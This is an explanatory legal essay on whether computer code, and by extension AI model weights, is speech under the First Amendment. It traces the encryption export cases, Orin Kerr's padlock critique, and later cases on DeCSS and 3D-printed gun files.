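# Orin Kerr's "Are We Overprotecting Code?" and whether AI model weights are speech

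## What did Bernstein and Junger decide about computer code?

In the 1990s, several American courts considered whether computer code counts as speech under the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Some held that it does. The legal scholar Orin Kerr objected in *Are We Overprotecting Code?* (2000) that their reasoning, taken literally, would make everything speech, even a padlock. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein used Kerr's padlock example to argue that publishing an AI model's weights is generally not speech. If Rozenshtein is right, a government can require a licence to publish weights much as it does to ship machine parts. Otherwise, it has to justify the requirement under free-speech rules.

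### Coverage, protection and scrutiny

Lawyers use the phrase "protected by the First Amendment" to mean two different things. One is coverage, which means that an activity counts as speech, so free-speech rules apply to a law restricting it. The other is protection, which means that those rules defeat the law. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), for example, the Supreme Court assumed that burning a draft card in protest communicated enough for the First Amendment to apply, but still upheld the conviction.

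First Amendment coverage depends mostly on the distinction between speech and conduct. A protest march counts as speech, for example, while an ordinary walk to the shops does not. Moerke (2000), in *Free Speech to a Machine*, observed that the Supreme Court has given "surprisingly little guidance" on how to tell them apart. Most of that guidance comes from cases about people who expressed themselves without words. In *Spence v. Washington* (1974), a man had hung a flag upside down with a peace symbol on it, and the Court asked whether he meant to convey a particular message and whether viewers were likely to understand it. The Court later warned that one can find a "kernel of expression" in almost anything people do, and that this is not enough for coverage.

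For covered speech, the test depends on what the law is aimed at. Courts apply strict scrutiny to laws aimed at the content of speech, such as a ban on leaflets criticising the army. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that burden speech only incidentally, such as a night-time limit on loudspeaker volume in a park. The government then needs to show only that the law serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and burdens speech no more than necessary.

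A prior restraint is a rule that requires official permission before publication, or forbids publication in advance. For example, a town might make its newspaper show each issue to the police chief before printing. Courts distrust such rules more than penalties imposed after publication. They look closely at how much discretion the official has, how long a decision may take, and how soon a refused applicant can go before a judge.

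### Source code and object code

Programmers write source code, in a language that people can read. Here is a two-line program in the language C:

```
int minutes_per_day(void)
{ return 24 * 60; }
```

Even a reader who has never programmed can guess that it works out the number of minutes in a day. A processor cannot run it in this form. Another program, a compiler, first has to translate it into object code, the machine-executable form. For an ordinary desktop processor the result can be as short as this:

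```
10111000 10100000 00000101 00000000 00000000 11000011
```

These six bytes of object code, a form people rarely read, put the number 1,440 where the calling program will read it and then return control to that program. The instructions no longer contain the name or the multiplication, which the compiler has already done.

Model weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that an AI model learns in training and that determine its outputs. Programmers don't write them, and they aren't compiled from human-readable source code. The courts of the 1990s did not consider model weights.

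### The export rules

Both cases were about encryption, the scrambling of messages so that only the holder of a key can read them. The American government treated encryption software as a matter of national security because foreigners could use it to keep secrets from American intelligence. Until late 1996, the State Department listed it as arms under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil-liberties group whose lawyers represented Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an algorithm had to submit his ideas for review, register as an arms dealer and apply for a licence, or face criminal penalties. The regulations counted disclosing the algorithm to a foreign person as "export", as Silva (2026) recounts in *Expressive Software Development*.

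In November 1996 President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department, whose Export Administration Regulations kept largely the same policy. Officials decided case by case whether an export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". The main exceptions were for mass-market products with short keys, which are easier to break. The rules also treated source code on paper differently from source code in electronic form. In *Encryption Source Code and the First Amendment*, Post argued that this distinction was insufficient and that the constitutional analysis should depend on whether somebody was using the code to convey ideas to an audience or to run a computer.

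### Bernstein

Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley when he devised an encryption system called Snuffle. He described it in an English paper and wrote it in C, with one file to encrypt and another to decrypt. The list of filings in Bernstein's *Bernstein v. United States* traces the dispute back to a request to the State Department in June 1992. The department wanted him to get a licence for the paper as well as the code. Bernstein sued in February 1995. By the first ruling, the claim about the paper was moot, leaving only the source code at issue.

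The government argued that the code was conduct because it was a working cryptographic product, made to do something rather than to convey a message. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the federal district court in San Francisco rejected this argument. Patel reasoned that a court asks whether conduct carries a message only after finding that the thing is conduct, and code is language. Patel saw no "meaningful difference" between a computer language and German or French, since each is a system of meanings that some community understands. It didn't matter that the code did something, since the punched roll of a player piano also drives a machine, and the law protects the music on it. Patel even called object code a language, because the object program "still contains the text of the source program", but the six bytes above don't contain the text of their source.

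Patel built on this ruling in December 1996, holding that the State Department's licensing of encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint. The controls had just moved to the Commerce Department, so the parties argued the case again under the new regulations, and Patel reached the same result in August 1997. The government appealed, and Patel's injunction was on hold during the appeal.

On 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, wrote for the majority on narrower grounds than Patel. Instead of relying on code being a language, Fletcher relied on the fact that cryptographers use source code to show one another their ideas, "in much the same way that mathematicians use equations". Source code was distinctive because people are meant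 to read it. The government argued that its rules were aimed only at what the code could do once compiled. Fletcher replied that this ignored the difference between source and object code, and that expressive writing keeps its First Amendment protection even if it has some degree of function. The panel did not say at what point function would outweigh expression, and it expressly declined to rule on object code.

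After finding that the First Amendment covered the code, the panel struck down the regulations because of how the licensing worked. They burdened scientific expression before publication, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. The panel did not decide whether a rule with fixed criteria, a deadline and prompt review by a judge would be constitutional.

Judge Nelson, dissenting in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, reasoned that people usually want encryption source code because, once compiled, it encrypts messages. Nelson accepted that academics such as Bernstein do use source code to teach and discuss, and that it is then expressive. The judges therefore agreed that source code is sometimes expressive and sometimes a tool, but disagreed about which use should govern a challenge to the regulations as a whole.

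The panel's opinion lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999, an order by Chief Judge Hug (1999) in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* withdrew the opinion and granted the government a rehearing en banc (before a larger group of the court's judges). The rehearing never took place.

The court papers do not support Rozenshtein's account that the State Department settled with Bernstein and let him post his work. In January 2000 the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for most encryption source code that was freely available, and asked only for notice, usually an e-mail giving the web address. Both sides then recommended sending the case back to Patel, and the Ninth Circuit did so in April 2000. They were still litigating more than two years later. In its *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2002), the Department of Justice wrote that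 after the new regulations "the appeal was remanded without running its course", and complained that Bernstein kept citing an appellate decision "that no longer exists".

Patel dismissed the case in 2003, relying on assurances the government's lawyer gave at an October 2002 hearing that officials would not enforce several parts of the rules against researchers like Bernstein. Bernstein (2003), in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, quotes Patel's order as saying he could come back "if and when there is a concrete threat of enforcement", which suggests that the parties had not settled. Sources differ on the legal form of the ruling. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* reports summary judgment for the government in July 2003 because Bernstein lacked standing, meaning a concrete enough injury to sue over. Silva, citing a later opinion in the same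 case, reports a dismissal as moot. Under either account, the court did not decide whether the new regulations were constitutional, and the 1999 opinion stayed withdrawn.

### Junger and Karn

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. He wanted to post encryption source code on the course website to show students how computers work. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, he also worried that the export regulations might keep him from admitting foreign students. He brought a facial challenge, meaning he challenged the regulations as written, not just as applied to him.

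Junger lost the first round in 1998, when the federal district court in northern Ohio, responding to Patel's early rulings, found encryption source code "inherently functional" and too rarely expressive to merit protection. In a passage that Junger circulated, the court reasoned that a recipe instructs a cook, but source code "actually performs the function it describes", like the circuitry in a telephone. Exporting it was therefore conduct that only occasionally communicates. The telephone comparison is factually weak because, as Fromer (2001) pointed out in *Constitutional Law*, source code can do nothing until something translates it into object code, which is not true of a circuit. Still, the translation takes only one command, which is less work than following a recipe.

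The Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, reversed in April 2000. Its opinion in *Junger v. Daley* compares source code to a musical score, which musicians can read but most of the public cannot. Chief Judge Martin also relied on the Supreme Court's view that the First Amendment plainly covers Jackson Pollock's paintings and Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", neither of which has a message that is easy to paraphrase. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code as "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas" about programming, the phrase that Kerr attacked.

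The Sixth Circuit's ruling that source code is "protected" did not give Junger the right to post his code. The court used the word to mean roughly what this report means by "covered". It treated functionality as a matter of scrutiny rather than coverage, saying that what the code can do "should be considered when analyzing the governmental interest" in regulating it. It then sent the case back for the district court to weigh national security against the free exchange of encryption source code, and to decide whether Junger could still bring a facial challenge now that the rules had changed.

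Fromer thought even this went too far. She proposed applying the *Spence* test to each kind of code. A script that a web browser downloads and runs without anyone looking at it would fail, because its author wants a machine to run it and doesn't expect anyone to read it. Junger's code would pass because he meant it to teach, and people who only wanted to encrypt their mail could download a finished program and would be unlikely to compile a professor's example. So Fromer would have kept the result and dropped the general rule. She and Patel disagree about where to begin. *Spence* is a test for conduct, and someone who thinks that writing in C is already language will see no reason to apply it.

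In a third case, *Karn v. Department of State*, a district court in Washington upheld the export rules in 1996 without deciding whether source code is speech. Camp and Lewis (2001) report in *Code as Speech* that this case also went back to the lower court after the law changed.

### "Code is speech"

*The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a law blog post, noted that the dismissal left *Junger* as the leading appellate decision on publishing cryptography. The blogger had doubted that a law teacher's complaint was strong enough to carry the issue, and admitted to having been wrong.

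*Bernstein* and *Junger* are narrower than their popular summary, "code is speech", which EFF has credited *Bernstein* with establishing. Read literally, the slogan includes object code, but only Patel's district court ruled in Bernstein's favour on that. The Ninth Circuit panel left object code aside, and the Sixth Circuit's holding concerns source code. People also use the slogan as though any code the First Amendment covers is therefore protected, but the Sixth Circuit sent the question of protection back to the trial judge. Rozenshtein reads *Bernstein* much more modestly, as holding that being code does not stop something from being speech, while whether a given piece of code is speech remains a separate question. That reading fits the Ninth Circuit's withdrawn opinion better than it fits *Junger*, since the Sixth Circuit's sentence has no exception for source code that nobody will ever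 read.

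## What is Kerr's padlock argument, and does it hold?

Orin Kerr trained as a mechanical engineer before he became a lawyer. He published *Are We Overprotecting Code? Thoughts on First-Generation Internet Law* in the Washington and Lee Law Review (Volume 57, Issue 4) in 2000, while he was a trial attorney in the computer-crime section of the Department of Justice, which was defending the export rules in court. In the padlock passage, which Rozenshtein reproduces at length, Kerr attacks one sentence of the *Junger* opinion.

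### The argument step by step

Kerr takes the court's reason for protecting source code and applies it to other things until it gives a result that nobody would accept.

1. The Sixth Circuit's reason for protecting source code was that it is "an expressive means" by which people exchange information and ideas about programming.
2. Every object conveys information about itself. If you have designed a new padlock and want to explain it to me, the best way is to give me one and let me take it apart. You could write a book about it, but I would learn less.
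3. The same is true of actions. Robbing a bank is the most instructive way to teach someone how to rob a bank, and a kick in the shins explains very well what a kick in the shins is.
4. Padlocks, robberies and kicks are therefore all expressive means for exchanging information and ideas about themselves, and the court's reason applies to them as much as to source code.
5. If everything is speech, the distinction between speech and conduct disappears. Rozenshtein spells out why this matters: the distinction is what "keeps the First Amendment from applying to everything". So the court's reason must be wrong.

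Kerr's wording differs from the Sixth Circuit's, but the court's wording doesn't exclude padlocks either. The court wrote about ideas "about computer programming", while Kerr writes about ideas concerning the thing itself. A student who reads Junger's encryption program learns more than how that program works, because she learns a method that she could write out again in another language. Similarly, someone who takes a padlock apart also learns how other padlocks work.

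A defender of *Junger* could accept that the First Amendment covers everything and rely on courts to decide which laws survive scrutiny. The bank robber would still go to prison, because the law against robbery serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech. Kerr's result is therefore less absurd than it sounds for crimes, but it is much worse for ordinary regulation. A state that required approval of each new padlock model before sale would be imposing a prior restraint, and it would have to defend its deadlines and its officials' discretion to a judge, as would almost every other licensing office. The Supreme Court also ruled out this approach in *City of Dallas v. Stanglin* (1989), where its examples of activities with only a "kernel of expression" were walking down the street and meeting friends at a shopping mall.

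### What the padlock proves

Kerr's argument shows that a thing isn't speech merely because it conveys information about itself, but it doesn't show that source code isn't speech. A book about padlocks also conveys information about itself, since anyone who holds it can see how the printer glued the spine. The First Amendment covers the book for a different reason, and there may be a different reason to cover source code too.

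Fletcher's opinion in *Bernstein* treated source code as speech because cryptographers write it for one another to read. Nobody makes padlocks for that purpose, so Kerr's argument has little force against *Bernstein*. It is stronger against *Junger*, but it doesn't answer all of the Sixth Circuit's reasoning. The court also described source code as the preferred method of communication among programmers, as Fromer notes, and compared it to a musical score. Either point would have supported a narrower holding than the court's.

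Kerr also limits his claim to cases where the only "expression" at stake is what an act or object reveals about itself. Couples fasten padlocks to bridges as a sign of love, a meaning that nobody could discover by taking the padlock apart. Kerr's argument leaves open whether the First Amendment covers that use of a padlock, or a program that someone publishes to make a political point.

The title of Golumbia's *Code Is Not Speech* (2016) is a stronger claim than Kerr's argument can support. But Golumbia mainly objects to people who treat "code is speech" as an "impenetrable legal shield" against regulation. Someone could agree with that objection, which is about protection, and still hold that the First Amendment covers a good deal of code.

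If Kerr is right, a plaintiff like Junger could still argue that the rules violated his own right to teach with his own program, but the facial challenge he actually brought becomes harder. If all source code is speech, every application of a source-code licensing rule restricts speech, but if only some of it is, a court has to decide whether the rule restricts so much speech that it should strike down the whole rule. Fromer had "grave doubts" that such a challenge could succeed, because most of the source code that travelled over the Internet went straight to a browser that ran it.

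Rozenshtein concludes from the passage that code is speech only where its expressive function outweighs its functional role. But people also use plenty of ordinary writing for practical ends. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), readers had become seriously ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit refused to apply product-liability law to the book's contents, which it called "pure thought and expression". People buy such a guide mainly to decide what to pick, so it might well not count as speech if the test only weighed its uses. Rozenshtein partly avoids this problem by also asking how far the code's form departs from normal language, and a mushroom guide is in plain English. But the two questions can lead to opposite conclusions about source code, which is readable but often has a purely practical use.

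### Tien's reply

The most obvious difference between source code and a padlock is that programmers write source code in a shared notation. Anyone who examines a padlock closely enough can see how it works, but the line `return 24 * 60;` informs a reader only because programmers have agreed what `return` and `*` mean. In *Publishing Software as a Speech Act* (2000), Lee Tien, one of Bernstein's lawyers, developed a theory of First Amendment coverage that explains why this difference matters.

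Philosophers of language call promises, requests and warnings speech acts, because people perform them by saying something. Tien argued that the First Amendment should presumptively cover all speech acts. Post quotes his definition, in which the speaker intends "to produce understanding in a hearer" through the conventional meaning of what the speaker says.

Kerr's examples fail this test. Someone who hands over a padlock may well want the other person to understand it, but that person would do so by inspecting the metal, which has no conventional meaning. Likewise, the person with the bruised shin learns from the pain, not from a convention. Junger's program passes because he wanted his students to understand it, and they could do so using the conventions of a programming language.

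Object code is a less obvious case. Its bytes have conventional meanings, which chip makers publish in manuals, but it usually fails Tien's test because hardly anyone who distributes it expects a person to understand it by reading the bytes. Whether code passes the test therefore depends on what somebody is doing with it. Tien wrote that one can't answer the coverage question "by looking at software as a thing" and should ask "how software is used in an act".

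According to Silva, Tien also argued that programming languages define communities of developers much as natural languages define communities of speakers, and that programmers work by standards of "beauty and elegance". The point about communities supports the claim that code has conventional meanings, but the point about beauty is weaker. It doesn't distinguish code from padlocks, because a locksmith can admire an elegant lock.

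A harder problem for Tien is that people often publish code for several reasons at once. Wagner (1999), in *The Medium is the Mistake*, imagines a programmer called Debra who writes Lucifer, a program for breaking into corporate and government computers. Debra thinks the laws against hacking give organisations a false sense of security. She also wants other programmers to see her ideas, and she hopes to sell the program as a tool for testing security. Sharing her ideas with programmers fits Tien's definition and selling a finished tool doesn't obviously fit it, but she may be distributing the same file in both cases.

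### Post's objection and his own test

Robert Post, in a comment on Tien's article, thought that the theory covered far too much. He says that contracts and product warnings are speech acts, and that courts enforce the law on both without asking whether it abridges free speech. Since people conduct most of social life in language, a First Amendment that covered every speech act would be "nothing like the First Amendment which we currently possess". Kerr's complaint about *Junger* is similar, but it concerns information rather than language.

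According to Post, Tien seemed willing to exclude some speech acts, such as fighting words (insults likely to provoke a fight). But deciding what else to exclude requires a view of what the First Amendment is for, and Tien had hoped to explain its coverage without one. Tien's definition of a speech act also leaves out things that courts cover, such as campaign spending, to which the Supreme Court applied the First Amendment in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976).

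None of this supports Kerr's padlock argument. Post's objection shows that conventional meaning isn't enough for First Amendment coverage, but Tien's distinction between a notation and a mere object still stands. Tien doesn't, however, provide a way to distinguish a published program from a signed contract.

Post's own test starts from social practices that he calls media for the communication of ideas, such as newspapers, films and scientific articles. Under his test, the First Amendment covers an activity when regulating it would affect one of these media in ways that matter to the values behind free speech, such as open debate or democratic self-government. Even an "unambiguously" functional thing can therefore be covered. His main example is the film projector. A law that required a licence to use one would raise a First Amendment question because cinema depends on projectors.

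Post's distinction between using source code to convey ideas and using it to run a computer follows from this test. Authors routinely publish procedures, such as how to diagnose an illness or carry out an experiment, and a procedure in a programming language is no different. The medium doesn't matter either, since an article in *Scientific American* doesn't lose its coverage when someone scans it and puts it on the Internet. But a customer who buys a disk of encryption software to scramble messages never reads the code, so regulating that sale looks to Post much like regulating computer hardware. Bennett's *Was I Speaking to You?* (2017) takes a similar view of source code that somebody develops purely as a means to an end, and finds that the courts had not addressed such code.

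On this test, Junger can have a First Amendment claim even if Kerr is right about the Sixth Circuit's reasoning. Junger's program was teaching material, and Post thought the trial court was "almost certainly incorrect" to deny that the First Amendment applied. Handing a padlock to a friend, by contrast, is not part of any medium of public discussion. The First Amendment might apply to a law that stopped lecturers from showing locks to their audiences, but that would be because of the law's effect on lectures, and it wouldn't protect someone selling padlocks in a shop.

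Post admits that his distinction is "messier" than one between paper and disks. A public website makes it messier still, because one visitor may read a program while another only runs it. Post would seem to answer that the First Amendment still covers a program that is really part of a public discussion, even if some visitors ignore the discussion. The government's concern about those visitors then bears on protection rather than coverage. This answer works for a professor's course page but is less convincing for someone who adds two paragraphs of commentary to a finished tool, and a court would have to look at how people actually use the site.

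Encryption software may matter to free speech even if nobody reads its code, because it keeps messages private. Tien had compared it to an envelope, and Post had no doubt that courts would apply the First Amendment to a law against envelopes. Post didn't try to settle whether controls on encryption software had an effect similar to such a law, which depended on facts about digital communication. Protecting private messages is a reason to apply the First Amendment to restrictions on some programs whether or not their source code is speech, and the padlock argument doesn't address it.

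Wagner focuses on the government's reason for regulating rather than on the thing it regulates. If that reason has nothing to do with suppressing expression, the First Amendment doesn't apply. In Kerr's robbery example, the law exists to stop people taking money, whatever a robbery might teach. But if a government banned padlocks, Kerr's other example, to keep people from learning how they work, the First Amendment would apply, and it should. Wagner concludes that courts don't need a special "law of software".

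Another of Post's examples, a ban on newsprint to save trees, shows the weakness of this approach. The government's reason has nothing to do with speech, but the ban could cripple newspapers, and it would be strange if the First Amendment had no bearing on it. Wagner calls his own approach imperfect. Post thinks coverage sometimes depends on what a law regulates and sometimes on why. His view seems better, though it gives courts two questions to answer.

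### A blueprint of the padlock

Suppose you publish a blueprint of the padlock instead of handing over the padlock itself. The blueprint gives every dimension, and a competent machinist could make the lock from it. Kerr's argument doesn't directly apply here, because the blueprint's information is about the padlock, not the sheet of paper. The blueprint also passes Tien's test, because its lines and symbols have conventional meanings and you intend a reader to understand them.

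Under Post's test, whether the First Amendment covers the blueprint depends on the setting. If the blueprint appears in a magazine article about lock design, it is covered as a published procedure, like an account of an experiment. If you send it to a factory with an order for ten thousand locks, it is part of a business transaction. A test based only on the document can't account for this difference, because the drawing is the same in both cases.

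First Amendment coverage wouldn't guarantee a right to publish. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about how to build a hydrogen bomb. The court accepted that an injunction would affect the magazine's First Amendment rights, but granted a preliminary one because of the danger to national security. Fromer compares the article to a recipe for a human to follow. A blueprint also gives a person instructions, and being useful for making a lock doesn't stop it from being speech.

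Now suppose you publish a file that a computer-controlled milling machine can use to cut the lock. An engineer can still open the file and study the design, but a person who has never thought about locks can load it, press a button and get a padlock. Someone had to understand the paper blueprint before anyone could make a lock from it. The file removes that requirement, so publishing it begins to resemble giving out padlocks. Source code is much the same, since one command can turn it into a working program.

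Tien argued that this kind of risk isn't unique to code. In a passage from his article posted on the mailing list of sudoroom, an Oakland hacker space, he writes that people can also use information about nuclear weapons, or even someone's name and address, unlawfully. That is a good reason not to deny coverage to code merely because it is dangerous. But a person has to read and understand an address or a bomb design before acting on it, while someone with the milling file can skip that step. Tien's examples don't show how much this difference should count.

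Post's distinction works better for this file than a general rule about files would. If lock designers post the file to a forum where they criticise one another's work, the First Amendment covers the posting, and a court deciding whether a restriction is valid can weigh how easy the lock is to make. If a company sells the file on a memory card for customers to plug into their machines, the sale looks like a sale of hardware. A public download page with thousands of visitors and almost no discussion is harder to classify. Under Post's test, the answer depends on what those visitors do with the file, which the person who posts it may not know in advance.

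## How have courts treated functional code since 2000?

In *Universal City Studios Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, agreed with Eric Corley that the First Amendment covers code but upheld an order against him. Corley published a magazine and a website for hackers. On the site he posted DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption on film DVDs and that any visitor could download and run. He also linked to other sites that offered it. Eight film studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 law that bans distributing tools for breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works. The trial judge ordered Corley to stop posting DeCSS and to stop knowingly linking to it.

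### Why Corley lost

The court reasoned that instructions are speech if they convey information that a person can understand, even if a machine can also carry them out. A recipe is still speech when it calls for an oven. Similarly, a programmer who reads a program learns something about instructing computers and may write better programs. The court applied this reasoning to object code as well as source code, because undisputed evidence showed that experienced programmers can read both. That went further than the Ninth Circuit panel did in *Bernstein*. Kerr's objection to *Junger* also applies to this reasoning, at least where the court relied on what a programmer learns by reading a program.

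Corley argued that code deserves as much protection as a blueprint. The Second Circuit disagreed because a blueprint produces nothing until somebody understands and acts on it, while a program may need only "a single click of a mouse". A paper drawing of a padlock differs from a file for a milling machine in the same way. This difference affected how strictly the court would review the ban on DeCSS, but not whether the First Amendment covered the program.

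The court used intermediate scrutiny because the DMCA applied to DeCSS for what it made a computer do, regardless of what it might teach a reader. Preventing unauthorized access to copyrighted films was an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas. The court then considered whether the ban burdened more speech than necessary. Posting DeCSS gave a working copy to anyone in the world with an Internet connection, and Corley had not proposed a narrower rule that would prevent this while letting him share the ideas in the code.

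It is hard to see what he could have proposed, because the text that informs a programmer is usually the same text that runs. On this reasoning, almost any ban on a program will pass the last part of the test once the government has a good reason to worry about people running it. The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, did at least consider how likely people were to run the program. He accepted a commentator's point that functionality is "a proxy for effects or harm", since a program does nothing until somebody uses it. But he thought it only rational to assume that once a program for breaking access controls was on the Internet, people would use it. That was a safe prediction about DVDs, but a court would need new evidence to make it about another kind of program.

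### Trading instructions

The Second Circuit had given a different program less protection a year earlier, in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Anthony Vartuli* (2000). AVCO sold software called Recurrence, which told customers when to buy and sell Swiss franc and Japanese yen futures. The federal futures regulator sued over AVCO's misleading advertisements and its failure to register as a trading advisor. Vartuli, one of the defendants, argued that requiring registration before publication was a prior restraint. The court agreed that the requirement would be a prior restraint if Recurrence were protected speech, but held that Recurrence was not protected speech, at least in the form AVCO sold it.

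The court relied on AVCO's advertisements, which promised customers "NOTHING to interpret" and told them to follow the signals "with no second-guessing". AVCO wanted the customer to behave like "an automaton", so the word "sell" on the screen worked like a command to a machine. One of the three judges declined to join this constitutional reasoning.

The result looks odd beside *Corley* because Recurrence gave its users messages in plain English and got no First Amendment coverage, while DeCSS, which most people couldn't read, was covered. The *Corley* court explained that the difference depends on whom the programmer is communicating with. It said that communication with a computer is never speech under the First Amendment, but communication with a program's user can be, depending on whether the user is supposed to think about it. The court also treated communication between programmers as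 speech, which *Vartuli* had not dealt with.

AVCO might have done better had it advertised Recurrence differently, because the court conceded that the program's signals could well have been speech for customers who treated them as advice to consider. In *Taucher v. Born* (1999), publishers of trading books, newsletters and software had won a First Amendment challenge to the same registration requirement in the federal district court in Washington, D.C.

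### How often does the government win?

Courts have usually followed *Corley* rather than *Vartuli*, accepting that the First Amendment covers the code but applying intermediate scrutiny and upholding the law. Langvardt (2023), in *Crypto’s First Amendment Hustle*, counted nine rulings since 2000 that went beyond whether the complaint stated a valid claim. The government's side won all nine. Several concerned DVD decryption or other uses of the DMCA. In another, a federal court in Arizona upheld the indictment of an engineer who had exported nuclear-reactor simulation software to Iran. Langvardt describes *Bernstein* as the only challenge to a regulation of code that ever brought down a government policy.

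The count is fair but needs some qualification. The Ninth Circuit withdrew its *Bernstein* opinion, so the one exception is not binding precedent. The nine cases include *Vartuli*, although the court there never reached intermediate scrutiny. In some of the others, judges decided only whether to grant or uphold a temporary order, not the final outcome. *Taucher* was decided too early to be counted, but it complicates the claim that only *Bernstein* succeeded, because the publishers won the right to sell their products, including software, without registering.

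Langvardt also leaves out rulings on the pleadings, where challengers have sometimes done better. In *CDK Global v. Brnovich* (2020), an Arizona court found that makers of software for car dealers had adequately alleged a protected interest in the content of their code. The software makers appear to have dropped the case later.

According to Silva, most courts accept code as speech but have struck down few statutes. Two appellate decisions from 2024 that Silva cites fit this pattern. In *Green v. Department of Justice*, the D.C. Circuit affirmed a ruling that upheld the DMCA against a challenge by technologists. In *United States v. Osadzinski*, the Seventh Circuit upheld the conviction of a man who had written a script for spreading Islamic State propaganda.

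Langvardt thinks governments win these cases because they rarely regulate code to suppress what it communicates. The old encryption rules were unusual in restricting what scholars could teach and publish. This explanation is plausible, but the way courts apply the test also helps the government, as *Corley* shows.

Coin Center, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, rejects this approach entirely. Its *Software is Speech* (2026) argues that Supreme Court precedent contains no lesser category of "functional" speech. Coin Center would instead ask whether a developer acts as an agent for users or makes decisions on their behalf. It draws this test from *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), which involved an unregistered publisher of an investment newsletter. But the Supreme Court decided *Lowe* by interpreting a statute and avoided the constitutional question, as the Second Circuit pointed out when Vartuli relied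 on it.

By 2025, governments were winning the cases Kerr thought they should win, but most courts still started from the broad view of First Amendment coverage that he had criticized.

### Files for printing guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company led by Cody Wilson, publishes computer files for making guns. Its best-known design is the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that anyone with a 3D printer can make without a serial number. The company first put such files online in 2012 and 2013. The State Department treated this as exporting arms, under the same regulations that Bernstein had challenged.

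Defense Distributed sued, and in 2015 a federal court in Texas refused to let it publish while the case continued, finding that its First Amendment claim was unlikely to succeed. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, affirmed in 2016 without deciding that claim. The State Department settled in 2018, after a change of administration. A group of states then sued to keep the files offline. Vanian (2018), in *3D-Printed Gun Blueprints Aren’t Allowed Online, Federal Judge Rules*, reported that on 27 August Judge Robert Lasnik blocked people from posting them.

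Separately, New Jersey's attorney general threatened in July 2018 to sue Defense Distributed unless it stopped publishing the files for the state's residents. In November the legislature made it a crime to distribute certain digital files to anyone in New Jersey who is not a licensed gun manufacturer. The law covers design files and similar code that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or a gun part. Defense Distributed mailed its files on memory cards for a few months, then put them back online in 2020 with a screening system that blocks unlicensed people in New Jersey.

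The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group whose members wanted the files, sued in Texas to challenge New Jersey's actions. In 2021 the Texas judge sent the case to a New Jersey court. The Fifth Circuit held in 2022 that the transfer was a mistake and had the Texas court ask for the case back, but the New Jersey court refused. In September 2023 the New Jersey court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs hadn't explained in their complaint what was expressive about the files. It offered them a chance to add facts, and they declined.

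### The Third Circuit adopts Kerr's objection

On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, the appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, affirmed the dismissal. Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote for all three judges that the First Amendment can cover code, but that courts may not assume it does, because code is "inherently functional". The person who relies on the First Amendment has to show that the use of the code at issue communicates ideas. Krause told courts to consider:

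- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code;
- how people use it in context;
- who is communicating through it, and with whom;
- what it is for;
- what, if anything, it communicates.

Junger's teaching program would probably pass, while a software update that a manufacturer sends straight to a washing machine, and that nobody reads, would probably fail. But Krause didn't rank the considerations, so they give little help with a program that some people study and many more just run.

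Krause cites Kerr's article several times and repeats his examples of the bank robbery and the kick in the shins to show that a capacity to communicate isn't enough for coverage. She uses this to reject *Junger*'s comparison between source code and a musical score, because a score is always for making music, which is itself expression, while some code does nothing expressive. The player piano that Judge Patel relied on in *Bernstein* doesn't undermine this reply, because it still produces music.

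Krause's test is closer to the questions Tien and Post asked about how people use software. She also compares code to navigation charts, drawing on *Winter*, in which the Ninth Circuit said that an aeronautical chart is more like a compass than a book because pilots use it as a tool. The court said this to explain why the mushroom guide in that case was different, so it is weak authority for denying First Amendment coverage to charts, let alone code.

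The Third Circuit left open whether gun files are speech because it found two gaps in the complaint. First, the plaintiffs hadn't identified which files the New Jersey law banned. Their list included text files about federal gun laws, and nobody could use those files to program a printer. Second, the plaintiffs had said almost nothing specific about what the files express. They alleged that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value, and that the files were "mere information stores" that don't run by themselves. Judge Krause thought the first claim was only a conclusion, and that the second left out what ideas the files conveyed and how people used them.

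Reactions to the ruling differed. Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF FILES PETITION FOR REHEARING IN NEW JERSEY 3D PRINTING LAWSUIT* (2026) attributed the dismissal largely to "legal technicalities". Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) said the decision had improved technology companies' chances of protection for their code, depending on how expressive judges find it. This seems right for a company in the Third Circuit that can explain what its code communicates, because that court had not previously decided whether the First Amendment covers code.

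### A second gun-file case

California sued CTRLPew, a Florida publisher, over its gun files in February 2026, and the company sued back in federal court within days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bonta ‘Ghost Gun’ Blueprint Suit Draws First Amendment Challenge* (2026). On 27 February, a federal judge in Florida called the Third Circuit's approach "persuasive" and refused temporary relief because CTRLPew hadn't given enough facts to apply the five considerations.

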